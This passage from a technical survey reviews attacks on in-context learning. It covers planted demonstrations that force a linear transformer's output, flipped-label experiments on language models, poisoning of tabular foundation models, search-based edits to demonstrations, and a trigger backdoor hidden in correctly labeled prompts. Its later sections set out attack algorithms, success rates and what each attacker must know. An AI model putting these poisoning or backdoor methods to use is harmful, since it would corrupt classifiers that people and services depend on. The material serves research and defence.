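An attacker who adds a demonstration with a large input vector to a fixed prompt can also change the model's predictions on more than one query. For example, adding a demonstration with input (11, 0) and label −1 changes the sum of $y_i x_i$ from (10, 0) to (−1, 0), and the model then mislabels every query.

Random label errors do much less harm, as in learning theory. If four of the ten clean labels flip, the sum falls from 6 to 1.2 and the answer is still +1. Frei and Vardi (2024), in *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context*, prove a general version of this for a linear transformer that classifies points from two clusters. The transformer tolerates random flips at any fixed rate below one half if it gets enough demonstrations and the clusters are far enough apart. Its training prompts contained no wrong labels.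 The small trained transformers in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) also classified clean queries well in some settings with 40% of the context labels flipped.

Frei and Vardi also show that in high dimensions the model can reproduce the wrong labels when it classifies the demonstrations' own inputs, yet still label new queries correctly, which they call *benign overfitting*. When the query is the same as a demonstration's input, that demonstration's term $y_i \langle x_i, x_i \rangle$ can exceed all the other terms combined. A randomly mislabeled demonstration rarely aligns this closely with a new query, but an attacker can create that alignment by copying the query into the context. Tolerance of random errors therefore doesn't protect against this attack.

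### Forcing any output with a single replacement

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, prove that an attacker who replaces any one demonstration can make a one-layer linear transformer output any chosen number $y_{\text{bad}}$. Let $W$ be the matrix that training has produced, and let $S$ be the sum of $y_i x_i^\top W x_q$ over the demonstrations that the attacker leaves alone. The replacement $(x_{\text{adv}}, y_{\text{adv}})$ then has to satisfy

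$$y_{\text{adv}}\, x_{\text{adv}}^\top W x_q = M y_{\text{bad}} - S$$

The attacker can draw an ordinary random input and solve for the label, or fix any nonzero label and solve for the input:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \frac{M y_{\text{bad}} - S}{y_{\text{adv}} \lVert W x_q \rVert^2}\, W x_q$$

One half of the planted pair can therefore always look normal. Only the second method works in classification, because the label must be −1 or +1. The result holds at every point in training, so stopping early doesn't help. Anwar and colleagues trace the weakness to the model's inability to identify and discard outliers, a limitation it shares with ordinary least squares, the textbook method for fitting a linear rule.

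The attacker must know the trained weights, the query and all the other demonstrations. With $d = 20$ and 40 demonstrations, a simple check on length would probably catch the planted input. An ordinary input has a length of about 4.5, but the attacker needs one about 14 long that points along the query to move the prediction by an amount equal to the planted label.

Anwar and colleagues then trained transformers with GPT-2's architecture on the same regression tasks, not on text. These models have softmax and several layers, so the attacker has no simple formula to solve and instead uses 100 steps of gradient descent to adjust a few demonstrations and move the output toward the target. In tests on 1,000 prompts and three training runs of an eight-layer model, changing one input brought the output very close to the target. An attacker who could change only labels generally had to change several.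 Longer contexts weakened attacks on a fixed number of demonstrations, but attacks on a fixed proportion did about the same damage at every length, which matches the arithmetic of the ten-demonstration example.

### Whether attacks carry over between models

If two models learn from demonstrations in the same way, an attack computed for one should also work on the other. Attacks computed from the theorem's formulas produced the intended wrong predictions in linear transformers that Anwar and colleagues had trained in the ordinary way. In GPT-2-style models of every depth tested, the same attacks caused large errors but not the intended predictions. This is evidence that the GPT-2-style models do not perform one step of gradient descent, although they solve the same regression tasks.

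Ordinary least squares, another proposed explanation, did not fit well either. Attacks computed against least squares affected some of the transformers similarly, but attacks computed against transformers affected least squares quite differently, so the transformers probably have weaknesses that least squares lacks.

Attacks transferred well between three-layer or six-layer models that differed only in their random training seed, but less well between larger ones. This weaker transfer would hinder an attacker who has to practice on a substitute model, but it may offer less protection in classification. The experiments measured how close the second model's output came to a target number, whereas an attacker with two labels only has to push the output across zero.

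Anwar and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which adds attacked prompts to the training data. They altered one or three demonstrations per prompt and used five gradient steps per attack to save time. Models trained against three altered inputs also became much more resistant to seven, with little loss of accuracy on clean prompts. Training against altered labels reduced accuracy more, and training against one kind of attack only modestly improved resistance to the other. Adversarially training a finished model for 100,000 steps worked about as well as training adversarially from the start for 500,000 steps. Seven of 40 demonstrations is only 17.5% of the context, and the tests used the same kind of search as the training, so a better search might do more damage.

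### Misleading the model with correct demonstrations

*On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who uses only true statements. The paper starts from the observation that GPT-2 completes "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis", but switches to "basketball" if the prompt first repeats the true sentence "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball" enough times. The smallest GPT-2 switched after two repetitions, the next size after eight and the third after eleven.

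Their mathematical model represents the misleading sentence as a demonstration just across the true boundary from the query. In the two-coordinate example, such a point is (−0.01, 0.8), whose correct label is −1. It contributes about −0.63, so ten copies outweigh the ten clean demonstrations. If the attacker moves the point to about (−0.01, 1), eight copies are enough, compared with seven when the attacker can use false labels. Requiring correct labels can therefore hinder an attack on a linear transformer very little.

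Li and colleagues use a context of $N$ copies of the misleading example and no clean demonstrations, so only what the model learned in training favors the right answer. The true rules in training all lie around a common direction, and the best-trained model begins gradient descent from that direction instead of from zero. This starting point is a simple version of the pretrained prior. Each of the model's $L$ layers then performs one descent step.

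The best step size is roughly proportional to $1/(nL)$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations in a training prompt. Each step closes part of the gap between the model's current output on the misleading example and that example's label. Li and colleagues obtain an upper bound on the error rate of the form

$$c_1 - c_2\left(1 - \frac{a}{L}\right)^L$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants and $a$ is $Nd/n$ up to constants and logarithms. The power on the right is the share of the gap that remains after $L$ steps. More misleading examples raise the bound, while more layers or longer training prompts lower it.

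Adding layers has a limited benefit, though. If $a = 0.5$, the remaining share is 0.50 with one layer, 0.56 with two and 0.60 with eight, and it never exceeds 0.61. An attacker could cancel the entire gain with 39% more copies. Doubling the length of the training prompts helps more, since it halves $a$ and raises the one-layer share to 0.75.

In experiments with 20-dimensional inputs, accuracy fell toward 50% as misleading examples were added. It fell more slowly in linear transformers that were deeper or trained on longer prompts. Depth also helped models with the GPT-2 architecture trained on the same task. The theorem assumes that $n$ is at least on the order of $d^2$, which is 400 here, but the training prompts had only 10 to 40 demonstrations, so the experiments support the trend but do not test the bound under its assumptions.

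Li and colleagues also tested four pretrained versions of GPT-2, with 12 to 48 layers, on facts about languages, countries, sports and cities. The deeper versions needed more repetitions before they gave the wrong answer, but they also differ in width and total size, so depth may not be the cause. The averages omit facts for which the answer never changed within the available prompt length. The repeated text, such as a sentence about basketball, is not a labeled demonstration, and repeating a word could make it a more likely answer without any learning from examples.

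Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from depth in GPT-2-style models with 2 to 16 layers. The two sets of experiments differ in several ways that could explain this.

| | Anwar and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Regression | Classification with two labels |
| Knowledge from training | No preferred direction for the rule | Approximate direction of the true rule |
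| Attack | Optimized for each model and query | Repeats one correct example |
| Effect of greater depth | No consistent gain | Slower loss of accuracy |

An attacker who optimizes the planted inputs can compensate for smaller steps by choosing a longer or better-aligned input, which isn't possible when the examples are fixed. In the analysis by Li and colleagues, depth helps by keeping the model closer to its prior, which is useful only if the prior favors the right answer. Their result is therefore weak evidence that larger models resist attackers in general.

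*Bigger Is Safer*, a preprint by Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), makes the broader claim that the disturbance a transformer can tolerate grows with the square root of the size of an attention head, a unit that computes attention. The disturbance is a change in the distribution of tasks, not a corrupted demonstration. The proof also assumes that a one-layer linear transformer performs ridge regression. Ridge regression requires a matrix recomputed from each context, but the formula that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved uses a matrix fixed in training.

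### What carries over to language models

In the proofs, the attacker chooses coordinates freely, but someone who attacks a language model can only choose words, and there may be no text whose vector is seven times the query's. Standard transformers also rescale each token's vector before attention, which limits differences in length. The example with limited length is therefore the better guide to attacks on language models, and exact control of the output with one demonstration probably does not carry over to them.

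Softmax attention has the same weakness, though the numbers differ. Suppose a single softmax layer uses the inner products as scores. Before softmax rescales the weights to sum to 1, the ten clean demonstrations have a combined weight of $10e^{0.6}$, or about 18. The planted input $7x_q$ has a weight of $e^7$, or about 1,097, so it receives 98% of the total and dominates even more than in a linear transformer. If planted inputs can be no longer than the query, each copy has a weight of about 2.7 and the attacker again needs seven copies. But a trained model can learn to make its attention more selective by multiplying the scores. If it multiplies them by five, the attacker needs only two copies.

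The labels +1 and −1 have no meaning in these small models beyond what the demonstrations convey. A language model already associates "Positive" with praise, which could help it classify clear reviews correctly despite false labels. Li and colleagues use a starting point that represents a preference for certain rules, but not the meaning of label words. None of these proofs predicts how many false labels would override that meaning.

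The contrast between random and adversarially chosen errors is the result most likely to carry over despite these differences, because it also holds for learners that don't use attention. The influence of similarity between the query and the demonstrations is also likely to carry over, since attention compares them with or without softmax. This matters when software retrieves demonstrations from a pool, because it would tend to fetch planted near-copies of the query first.

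The gradient-descent account has weaker support as a description of language models. It failed the transfer test on small GPT-2-style models trained for regression, the task theorists developed it for. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

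## Experiments that give demonstrations the wrong labels

Researchers have flipped demonstration labels in language model prompts to find out how many wrong labels it takes to override the meaning of words such as "Positive". The first results, from 2022 and 2023, seemed to contradict each other.

### Early results that seemed to disagree

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 16 demonstrations random labels and tested models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification. Replacing the demonstrations' texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing which labels exist, what the texts are like and how the prompt is laid out.

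Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, fitted a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of demonstrations with correct labels, using 17 classification datasets. On average, accuracy fell by 0.309 points for each percentage-point drop in correct labels, or about 31 points between all correct and all wrong. On one hate-speech dataset, the drop was 0.815 points for each percentage point.

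Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped a growing share of the labels in prompts with 32 demonstrations. When every label was flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%, below the 50% that guessing would give. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell only to chance, and the smallest models' answers hardly changed.

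Part of the disagreement comes from the share of labels changed. A random label in a two-label task is right half the time, so about half the demonstrations in Min and colleagues' random-label prompts for such tasks were correct. When they made every label wrong, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 10 points in classification.

The choice of tasks also matters, because wrong labels can't lower accuracy much when a model is already close to guessing. Several of the models that Min and colleagues tested did little better than guessing on many datasets even with correct labels. Yoo and colleagues found the lowest sensitivity on such tasks, and averaging over all tasks hides the large losses on others. Wrong labels can also do harm by changing how often each label appears. Yoo and colleagues tested for this effect by balancing the demonstrations on datasets where one class is rare,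 and the average slope was still 0.189 for one model and 0.308 for another.

The effect of model size is harder to isolate. Yoo and colleagues found that sensitivity to wrong labels rose with size up to about 6 billion parameters and then levelled off. Wei and colleagues class every GPT-3 model as small, even the one with 175 billion parameters, because none of them reversed its answers. Their definition of "large" therefore depends partly on the behavior that size is meant to explain.

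Training affects how readily a model follows flipped labels. With all labels flipped, Google's PaLM fell to as low as 31% accuracy, but Flan-PaLM, the same model after further training on instructions, never fell clearly below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that this effect can be undone by further training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels. Although that training included no flipped labels, it improved Flan-PaLM's performance on them by 26.5% to 34.0% on average, depending on the model's size. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that LLaMA and Falcon, open models of the time, usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, even at the largest context sizes tested.

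### How many false labels outweigh a prior

A small calculation shows how random labels can be nearly harmless while flipped labels reverse a model's answers. Suppose a classifier considers only two rules, the true one and its exact reverse, and starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the true rule. Suppose also that it expects a third of all labels to be mistakes. A false label then has probability 2/3 under the reversed rule and 1/3 under the true one, so each false demonstration favors the reversed rule by 2 to 1. After $n$ of them,

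$$P(\text{reversed rule}) = \frac{2^n}{2^n + 9}$$

This probability is 1/10 at the start, 8/17 after three false demonstrations and 16/25 after four. A classifier that follows the more probable rule therefore answers every query correctly after three but wrongly after four.

A correct demonstration favors the true rule by the same 2 to 1. Equal numbers of true and false labels cancel out and leave the odds at 9 to 1. Random labels in a two-label task have roughly the same effect. To make the false rule more likely than the true one, an attacker needs at least four more false demonstrations than true ones. Against eight true demonstrations, that means 12 false ones, or 60% of all the demonstrations.

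The assumed rate of labeling mistakes matters as much as the prior, because a classifier that gives its demonstrations more weight is easier to mislead. At an assumed rate of only one in ten, each false demonstration would favor the reversed rule 9 to 1. One would make the two rules equally likely, and two would raise the reversed rule's probability to 90%.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a similar formula to language models. In it, later examples add less evidence than earlier ones:

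$$\log \frac{P(\text{reversed})}{P(\text{true})} = \log \frac{1}{9} + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of false demonstrations, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the effect of additional examples shrinks. The prior odds are the same as in the example above. With $\gamma = \log 2$ and $\alpha = 0$, the formula reproduces that example. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, the attacker would need 11 false demonstrations instead of four to pass 50%, and 16 to reach 16/25.

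Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on financial news sentences whose three sentiment labels had been permuted. The formula's predictions for held-out data had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's behavior. The model adopted the permuted labels, but only after far more examples than it needed to imitate a persona such as a narcissist. A close fit doesn't establish that a language model updates probabilities consistently, and researchers have tested that separately.

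### Losing the rule and learning its reverse

The calculation leaves out a third possibility, that the labels carry no information. A model that mostly treats the labels as uninformative would drift toward guessing and never apply the reversed rule. Guessing is enough for an attacker who only wants to cause errors, but an attacker who wants the model to mark praise as Negative and complaints as Positive has to push accuracy on a two-label task close to zero.

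A model with 50% accuracy could be guessing, giving every input the same label, or applying the reversed rule to half the queries and the true rule to the rest. Even 0% accuracy doesn't always mean that the model applied the reversed rule. The two models that fell to 0% in Liu's experiment may have repeated the only label in their context.

Krishna Kumar tested whether eight models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, can learn a reversed rule. Each model received one, two, four or eight demonstrations, with either correct or systematically flipped labels. For tasks with more than two labels, flipping moved every label one step around a cycle, so that World became Sports and Sports became Business.

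Besides accuracy, Krishna Kumar measured *prior alignment*, how often the model's answer matches the one it gives without demonstrations, and *prompt alignment*, how often it matches the label that the demonstrated rule would give. The table below shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in percent. The last column is 100 minus the sum of the two before it.

| Task and dataset | Accuracy, no demonstrations | Accuracy, eight correct | Accuracy, eight flipped | Prompt alignment, eight flipped | Neither |
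|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, SST-2 | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 | 52.6 | 0 |
| Sentiment, IMDB | 92.4 | 93.7 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 0 |
| Paraphrase, MRPC | 69.2 | 64.6 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 0 |
| Paraphrase, QQP | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 | 28.4 | 0 |
| Hate speech, ETHOS | 66.4 | 66.8 | 53.7 | 46.3 | 0 |
| Inference, SNLI | 60.2 | 74.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 | 22.3 |
| Inference, MNLI | 60.9 | 77.6 | 58.9 | 27.0 | 14.1 |
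| News topic, AG News | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 | 20.8 | 35.3 |

Flipped labels greatly reduced accuracy without teaching the flipped rule. The clearest case is AG News, where accuracy was 42 points lower than with correct labels. Only 20.8% of the answers followed the demonstrated cycle, less than the 25% expected from guessing among four labels, and more than a third matched neither the true labels nor the demonstrated cycle. On QQP, eight demonstrations with false labels raised accuracy by 31 points over a prompt with no demonstrations. That fits Min and colleagues' view that a demonstration can be useful for its format even when its label is wrong.

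Krishna Kumar concludes that demonstrations refine a model's prior but can't replace it. The semantic override rate can't support this conclusion because it is zero by definition, and the prior-alignment figures support it only weakly. On SST-2, 89.8% of the model's answers after eight correct demonstrations matched its answers without any, but two unrelated classifiers with the same accuracies would agree about 84% of the time. On QQP, only 34.9% matched.

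Some other models went further toward reversal. Accuracy on SST-2 fell to 37.4% with eight flipped demonstrations for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no instruction training, so the model followed the reversed rule on 62.6% of queries. Its accuracy with one, two and four flipped demonstrations was 78.5%, 83.4% and 66.4%. The sharpest drop came between four demonstrations and eight, the most tested, so the experiment may have stopped too early to show a full reversal. A full reversal would have lowered accuracy to about 8%, since the model scored 91.9% with correct labels.

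The instruction at the top of each prompt may also have made the models less likely to follow the flipped labels. The instruction was to label the review's sentiment as POS or NEG, which conflicted with the flipped demonstrations. Yoo and colleagues had found that more detailed task descriptions make models less sensitive to wrong labels.

### Flipped labels in newer and larger models

Later experiments make it unlikely that small models are unable to follow flipped labels. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* used prompts with 12 demonstrations and no instruction, and tested base models on simple distinctions such as animals against food. It measured the *margin*, the log-probability of the label the demonstrations call for minus that of the other label. Each prompt appeared once with ordinary labels and once with the two words exchanged, so the margin could be split into a part $R$ that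 follows the demonstrations and a part $P$ that follows the meanings of the words:

$$m_{\text{ordinary}} = R + P, \qquad m_{\text{flipped}} = R - P$$

For Qwen3-4B, the ordinary margin was about 5.4 and $R$ was about 2.9, so $P$ was about 2.5. With flipped labels, the two parts nearly cancel, leaving a margin of about 0.3 in favor of the flipped label, or odds of 1.4 to 1. Two other models with about 3 billion parameters gave similar results. A small change to the prompt could make a model this evenly balanced favor either label, which may be why different experiments on small models reached different conclusions.

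Across Qwen models, the flipped-label margin rose from −0.03 at 0.6 billion parameters to +1.05 at 8 billion. On average, the smallest model favored neither label, while the 8-billion model favored the flipped label by almost 3 to 1. Wei and colleagues had found such reversals only in much larger models. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also reports that models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters that replace some or all of their attention with another mechanism learned flipped labels to some extent. These models improved with more flipped demonstrations, but less than transformers did.

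Model size had no consistent effect in Krishna Kumar's experiments. With eight demonstrations with flipped labels on SST-2, the Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters reached 66.9%, 81.6% and 63.0% accuracy. All three were instruction-tuned, which might obscure an effect of size.

Published flipped-label tests of text models released in 2025 and 2026 appear to stop at 12 billion parameters. The nearest evidence for larger models comes from ones that also take images. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models with up to 32 billion parameters on pictures altered so that the expected answer was wrong. Sixteen demonstrations greatly raised the probability of the correct answer on those pictures and left it largely unchanged on real ones. But these demonstrations were truthful, and the altered pictures supported the correct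 answer. The demonstrations may have taught the models to look more carefully, which would not necessarily make them accept false labels.

Bigelow and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, adopted personas after only a few examples, substantially faster than models with about 8 billion parameters. If the same held for flipped labels, larger models would be easier to mislead. This is a guess for the much more capable systems of 2026, because their later training could strengthen or weaken their reliance on demonstrations.

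### False rows in a table

In experiments on tables, the labels have no meaning as words. A *tabular foundation model* is a transformer pretrained, mostly on synthetic tables, to classify rows of a new table from labeled rows given as context. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) attacked two of these models, TabICL and TabPFN, on 30 public datasets with two classes and only numerical columns.

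The attacker wants one particular row, the target, to receive the wrong label. This requires write access to the table and knowledge of the target's values, but no knowledge of the model. Someone who records past cases and later submits one of their own could meet both conditions. The attacker overwrites between one and five randomly chosen context rows with exact copies of the target that carry the wrong label. Of the targets that each model had classified correctly before the attack, the following shares flipped:

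| False copies in the context | TabICL | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 65% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% |
| 3 | 94% | 97% |
| 4 | 97% | 99% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% |

Most contexts held 2,400 rows, so a single false copy was often only 0.04% of the context. In a control experiment, Alparslan inserted the same copies with their true labels. Only one correct prediction flipped across every dataset, model and number of copies, so the false label caused the effect rather than the presence of a copy. Adding one correctly labeled copy also corrected about four in five of the previously wrong predictions.

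The attack hardly affected the other test rows. A standard measure of how well the models separated the two classes changed by at most 0.001 on those rows, averaged over the datasets, so someone who monitors only overall performance would miss the attack. Flipping the labels of the most central rows, an untargeted attack that Alparslan cites from earlier work, lowered accuracy by only a few points.

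Adding one mislabeled copy of the target flipped the prediction for every attacked target on some datasets and for none on others. An exact duplicate with the true label offered protection. The context already contained one for 17 targets, and no single mislabeled copy flipped the prediction for any of them.

TabPFN classifies by a weighted vote over the labels of the context rows, and one false row can change the result even among thousands. Where a single false copy flipped the answer, it received 31% of the vote on average, not enough to win alone. But the share going to genuine rows of the wrong class rose from about 11% to 45%. In a linear transformer, a planted demonstration adds its own term to the sum and leaves the others unchanged. In TabPFN, the false copy seems to have changed how much the genuine rows counted, although Alparslan measured the weights without intervening on them.

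Some conventional classifiers share this weakness. Alparslan trained three of them on the same poisoned tables. One false copy flipped 98.7% of targets for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, 52% for CatBoost, another tree-based method, and 1.8% for logistic regression, which fits a single linear rule. A linear rule can't easily make an exception for one point, but the same constraint made logistic regression the least accurate of the models without an attack.

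Numerical tables contain no word meanings, which removes one obstacle for the attacker. Swapping the two labels throughout a sentiment prompt would make the demonstrations contradict the word meanings the model learned in training. Swapping them throughout a numerical table would produce another valid table, and the model would have no basis for favoring the original. The only evidence against a mislabeled row is therefore the genuine rows, and a mislabeled exact copy of the target is closer to the target than any of them.

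Word meanings explain only part of the gap between the two kinds of experiment. Krishna Kumar tried to reverse a rule for all queries, while Alparslan changed the answer for one. The table attack also used exact copies of the query, which none of the flipped-label tests on text did. Near-copies, which would be harder to detect, haven't been tested on tables either.

When a text classification prompt uses "A" and "B" or "foo" and "bar" instead of "Positive" and "Negative", the model also has little besides the demonstrations to indicate which label is which. In the margins measured for Qwen3-4B, the meaning of the label words contributed almost as much to the right answer as 12 correct demonstrations. Replacing descriptive labels with arbitrary codes may therefore make a classifier much easier to reverse with wrongly labeled demonstrations.

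## Experiments that rewrite the text of demonstrations

An attacker who can't falsify labels may still control the wording of demonstrations. The attacks below rewrite that wording without changing any labels. Most also leave the query alone, but a backdoor needs a trigger in the query too.

### The search for damaging words

Take demonstrations $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_M, y_M)$ and a query $x$ with correct label $y$. An attacker who wants any wrong answer looks for replacement texts that solve

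$$\min_{x'_1, \dots, x'_M} \; p(y \mid C', x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x_i, x'_i) \le \varepsilon_i \text{ for every } i$$

$C'$ is the context with the new texts, $d$ measures how much a text differs from the original, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the poisoning budget allotted to demonstration $i$. An attacker with a target label $t$ maximizes $p(t \mid C', x)$ instead.

There is no formula for text like the one for linear transformers, because words can't vary continuously. Choosing one token in each of eight demonstrations from a vocabulary of 32,000 already gives about $10^{36}$ combinations. The attacks differ mainly in how they search these combinations and in what the attacker has to know.

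### Small edits, for one query or for many

advICL, the attack in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, first deletes each word of the demonstrations in turn to find which ones most affect the correct label's score. Starting with the most important word, it then tries inserting a character, deleting one, swapping characters and replacing the whole word. It keeps the edit that most lowers the correct label's probability, as long as each demonstration stays similar enough to the original. The cosine between their sentence vectors must be at least 0.8, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. The attacker needs the model's next-token scores but not its weights.

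One of the attacked models was LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023. With eight demonstrations, the attack reduced its accuracy on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, from 77.8% to 1.8%. The attack success rate, which counts only queries the model classified correctly before the attack, was 97.7% on DBpedia and 56.4% on SST-2, a set of film reviews.

Annotators judged about 90% of a sample of successful attacks to be coherent, grammatical and fluent. They were lenient, since the texts contain visible misspellings, and a spelling checker would probably flag more of the texts than they did.

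These figures come from edits tailored to each query, which a transferable version of the attack doesn't require. It picks 15 queries that the model classifies correctly and attacks them one at a time, keeping a new set of demonstrations only if the set lowers accuracy on the 15 as a group. After three rounds, the attacker tries the final demonstrations on unseen queries. The table gives LLaMA-7B's average accuracy, in percent, on those unseen queries with eight demonstrations.

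| Dataset | Clean | Edits made for one other query | Edits made for 15 other queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 78.6 | 52.7 | 21.7 |
| SST-2 | 93.7 | 71.4 | 55.3 |
| TREC (types of question) | 59.4 | 54.3 | 29.7 |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 63.9 | 65.3 | 57.7 |

The middle column is also a rough control, because it measures how much the edited texts harm queries they were not tailored to. On TREC and RTE that harm is small, so most of the tailored attack's success on those tasks depends on knowing the query.

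### Suffixes found by gradient search

In their hijacking attack, Zhou and colleagues use the model's gradients to choose a short suffix for each demonstration, which makes the search far more efficient. Inside the model, an embedding (a vector of numbers) represents each token. If $L$ is the loss, which falls as the target label becomes more probable, then replacing one suffix token with another changes it by roughly

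$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})^\top \nabla L$$

where $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the two embeddings and $\nabla L$ is the gradient at the old one. A single gradient therefore gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. The estimate is crude because tokens lie far apart, so the algorithm only uses it to draw up a shortlist. It runs the model on a random sample from the shortlist, keeps the best replacement and starts again.

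For sentiment classification, Zhou and colleagues computed the suffixes from two queries and tested them on 1,000 others, with "positive" as the target label. The newest model they attacked was Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024. The attack reduced its accuracy on negative SST-2 reviews from 86.0% to 73.4% with two demonstrations, from 91.6% to 8.2% with four, and from 81.0% to zero with eight. With eight demonstrations, accuracy on positive reviews reached 100%, so the model labeled every review positive. Suffixes computed for one set of demonstrations also worked on other sets, and suffixes computed on Rotten Tomatoes reviews worked on SST-2.

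Access to gradients mattered a lot for some models. Zhou and colleagues also ran a greedy search that chooses suffix tokens using only the loss, not gradients. With eight demonstrations, it lowered LLaMA-13B's accuracy on negative reviews from 90.0% to zero, as the gradient search did. But Llama 3.1 8B still classified 84.8% of negative reviews correctly after the greedy search, slightly more than without an attack.

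### Edits that aim at the model's internal state

An attacker can also choose edits without using label probabilities. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ICLPoison, which selects text changes by their effect on the model's *hidden states*, the vectors that each transformer layer computes for every token and passes to the next layer. The paper describes three strategies for finding such changes and reports that the attacks can significantly reduce performance, including on GPT-4.

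This approach helps an attacker who poisons a pool of demonstrations without knowing the queries. If damaged hidden states carry poor information about the task, the model should do worse on many different queries. The GPT-4 experiments also imply that the edits transfer to some extent between models, because OpenAI does not release GPT-4's hidden states and an attacker has to find the edits on another model.

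### A budget spread over demonstrations that arrive one by one

The attacks described so far assume that all the demonstrations are already in place. Chu, Zhao and colleagues, in *BAM-ICL* (2025), assume instead that demonstrations arrive in sequence and that the attacker can edit only the current one. The attacker then has to decide how much of the budget to use on that demonstration and how much to keep for later ones.

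The attack settles this in advance on sample data from the same task. It perturbs the embeddings of all the sample demonstrations together, under one overall limit $\varepsilon$, and records how large a perturbation $\delta_i$ each position received relative to its embedding $e_i$. The share for position $i$ is

$$\gamma_i = \frac{\lVert \delta_i \rVert / \lVert e_i \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert \delta_j \rVert / \lVert e_j \rVert}$$

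During the attack, demonstration $i$ gets a budget of $\gamma_i \varepsilon$. The algorithm perturbs the demonstration's embedding within that budget, looks for real words near the perturbed vector, and chooses the one that raises the loss most. It changes at most three tokens per demonstration.

On SST-2 with 12 demonstrations, the success rate against OPT-30B, an open Meta model from 2022, was 42.1%. It was 31.9% when the budget was split evenly, and 62.3% for an attacker who could edit all the demonstrations at once. Planning how to split the budget therefore raised the success rate by about ten points, while lacking access to the rest of the context lowered it by about 20.

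There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The clean accuracies for 12 demonstrations match those in an earlier paper on backdoors, discussed next, to two decimal places in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Those for three demonstrations are each exactly 2.00 points lower. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. Chu and colleagues also report success rates of 93% and 99% for an OPT model on SST-2 with three modified tokens, while the rates in their main comparison for the same dataset range from 37% to 53%. The ordering of the three methods is more credible than any single figure because it recurs across models.

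The threat model also conflicts with the algorithm. Chu and colleagues describe the attacker as having no access to the model's parameters, but the algorithm uses gradients of the loss. A black-box attacker would have to compute these on a substitute model. Demonstrations altered using OPT-1.3B also worked against Llama 2, with success rates 6 to 13 points lower depending on the dataset and the number of demonstrations.

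### A trigger planted in correctly labeled demonstrations

A backdoor leaves most queries unaffected but changes the model's answer when the query contains a trigger. In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) describe ICLAttack, a backdoor attack that involves no search. They append a harmless sentence, the trigger, to several negative demonstrations in a sentiment prompt and keep the labels correct. When the same sentence ends a positive review in the query, the model tends to answer Negative.

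The demonstrations fit two rules equally well. The first labels text by sentiment, and the second does the same except that it labels any text containing the trigger as negative. Correct labels offer no protection because nothing in the context contradicts the second rule.

The attacker controls how the service builds its prompts, while users submit only queries. Someone also has to put the trigger into the query, which could be an accomplice, such as the spammer in the case of a spam filter. Another version of the attack avoids this step because its trigger is a change to the phrase that introduces the label. The attacker makes this change in some demonstrations and in the template around the query, so any user's query can set off the backdoor.

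Zhao and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1.3 to 180 billion parameters. They used about 10 to 12 demonstrations, four to six of them poisoned. On SST-2, the trigger sentence had a 99.8% success rate against OPT-6.7B. Clean accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 91.2% for an unpoisoned prompt, so monitoring accuracy on ordinary queries would not reveal the attack. For Falcon-180B, the largest model, the success rate was 86.6%.

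In a control where the trigger appeared in the query but not in the demonstrations, OPT-6.7B gave the target label to only 2.6% of the queries whose correct label was the other one, so the poisoned demonstrations caused almost all of the effect. A further test on GPT-4 had a success rate of 92.7%, but it involved summarization and changed the labels too, so it doesn't show that the clean-label attack also works on that model.

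### Why the success rates don't form a ranking

The table lists the four attacks with comparable classification figures. The bottom rows give one SST-2 result for each attack. For the two optimized attacks that cover several generations of models, that result is for the newest model available.

| | advICL | Gradient-guided suffixes | BAM-ICL | ICLAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Next-token scores | Gradients | Gradients, from the victim or a substitute | None, but control of the prompt |
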